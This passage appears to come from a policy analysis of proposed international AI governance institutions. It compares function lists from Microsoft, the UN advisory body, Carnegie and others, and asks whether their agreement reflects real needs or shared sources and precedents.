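Microsoft's list has the same problem. The IAEA and the Financial Stability Board both manage global risks, but the IAEA sends inspectors, while the Board mainly publishes warnings and helps governments cooperate. A government might welcome one and reject the other. ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force both set standards, but only ICAO is based on a treaty. A precedent shows what powers, membership and legal form an institution might have, which the name of its function does not.

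Microsoft's editors also relied on analogies, because they derived their functions from the bodies they studied. Their method could not reveal a function that none of those bodies performs. If they had included the World Trade Organization, for example, they might have listed settling disputes between states as a separate function. It is better to start with functions when deciding what needs doing, and then use precedents to decide how to do it and anticipate what might go wrong.

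### Is the agreement independent?

Several lists with similar categories could be good evidence that the categories reflect real needs. The evidence is weaker if the authors took the categories from one another, and many of them had the chance. Ho and colleagues' list came first, in July 2023, and is the only one that could not have drawn on any of the others. The links since then are close:

| List | Known links to earlier lists |
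|---|---|
| Maas and Villalobos's review | Cites Ho and colleagues throughout |
| UN advisory body | Used a survey of academic research |
| Carnegie | Cites Ho and colleagues and the review for its functions |
| 17-mechanism study | Started from the UN body's functions and cites Ho and colleagues |
| Microsoft | One signatory of the foreword sat on the UN body |
| Building blocks | Drew on the review and share an author with it |

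These are not seven separate confirmations, because some of the lists cite earlier ones. But they don't simply copy them. The building blocks have the closest connection to the review and still match only two of its seven roles, while the UN body's functions, with a looser connection, match three. Authors who knew the earlier categories were willing to change them, so they presumably found the ones they kept, such as the distribution of benefits, useful. This is weaker evidence for a category than if they had arrived at it independently.

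Shared precedents are a more serious problem, because they can produce agreement even between authors who never read each other. The IPCC, the IAEA, ICAO and CERN recur in nearly all of this work, and anyone who starts with those four will probably end up with the categories of science, inspection, standards and research. Microsoft chose its institutions because others were already discussing them, so its case studies show how those institutions work but do little to test whether they were the right ones to study.

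The lists may agree partly because they describe what international institutions normally do in any field. In that case, their agreement wouldn't show that AI needs every function listed. The Microsoft volume uses a theory by the political scientist Robert Keohane, in which international institutions help information to flow, deter rule-breaking and reduce the effort of cooperating. A scientific panel mainly serves the first purpose, an inspectorate the second and a standards body the third. The same categories would suit climate change or banking.

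A better test would use people who had not read these lists. One group could start from a record of AI incidents and ask which incidents governments could not have handled alone. Another could start from less familiar precedents, such as the chemical weapons inspectorate and the international food standards body, which the review suggests. Categories that both groups arrived at would deserve more confidence.

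The founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization is the closest thing to such a test so far. Governments signed it under Chinese leadership, and it probably owes little to this literature. It gives some independent support for treating distribution, coordination and joint research as separate jobs, but none for enforcement or emergency response. Their absence is weak evidence against those two roles, since governments leave out functions they dislike as well as ones they consider unnecessary.
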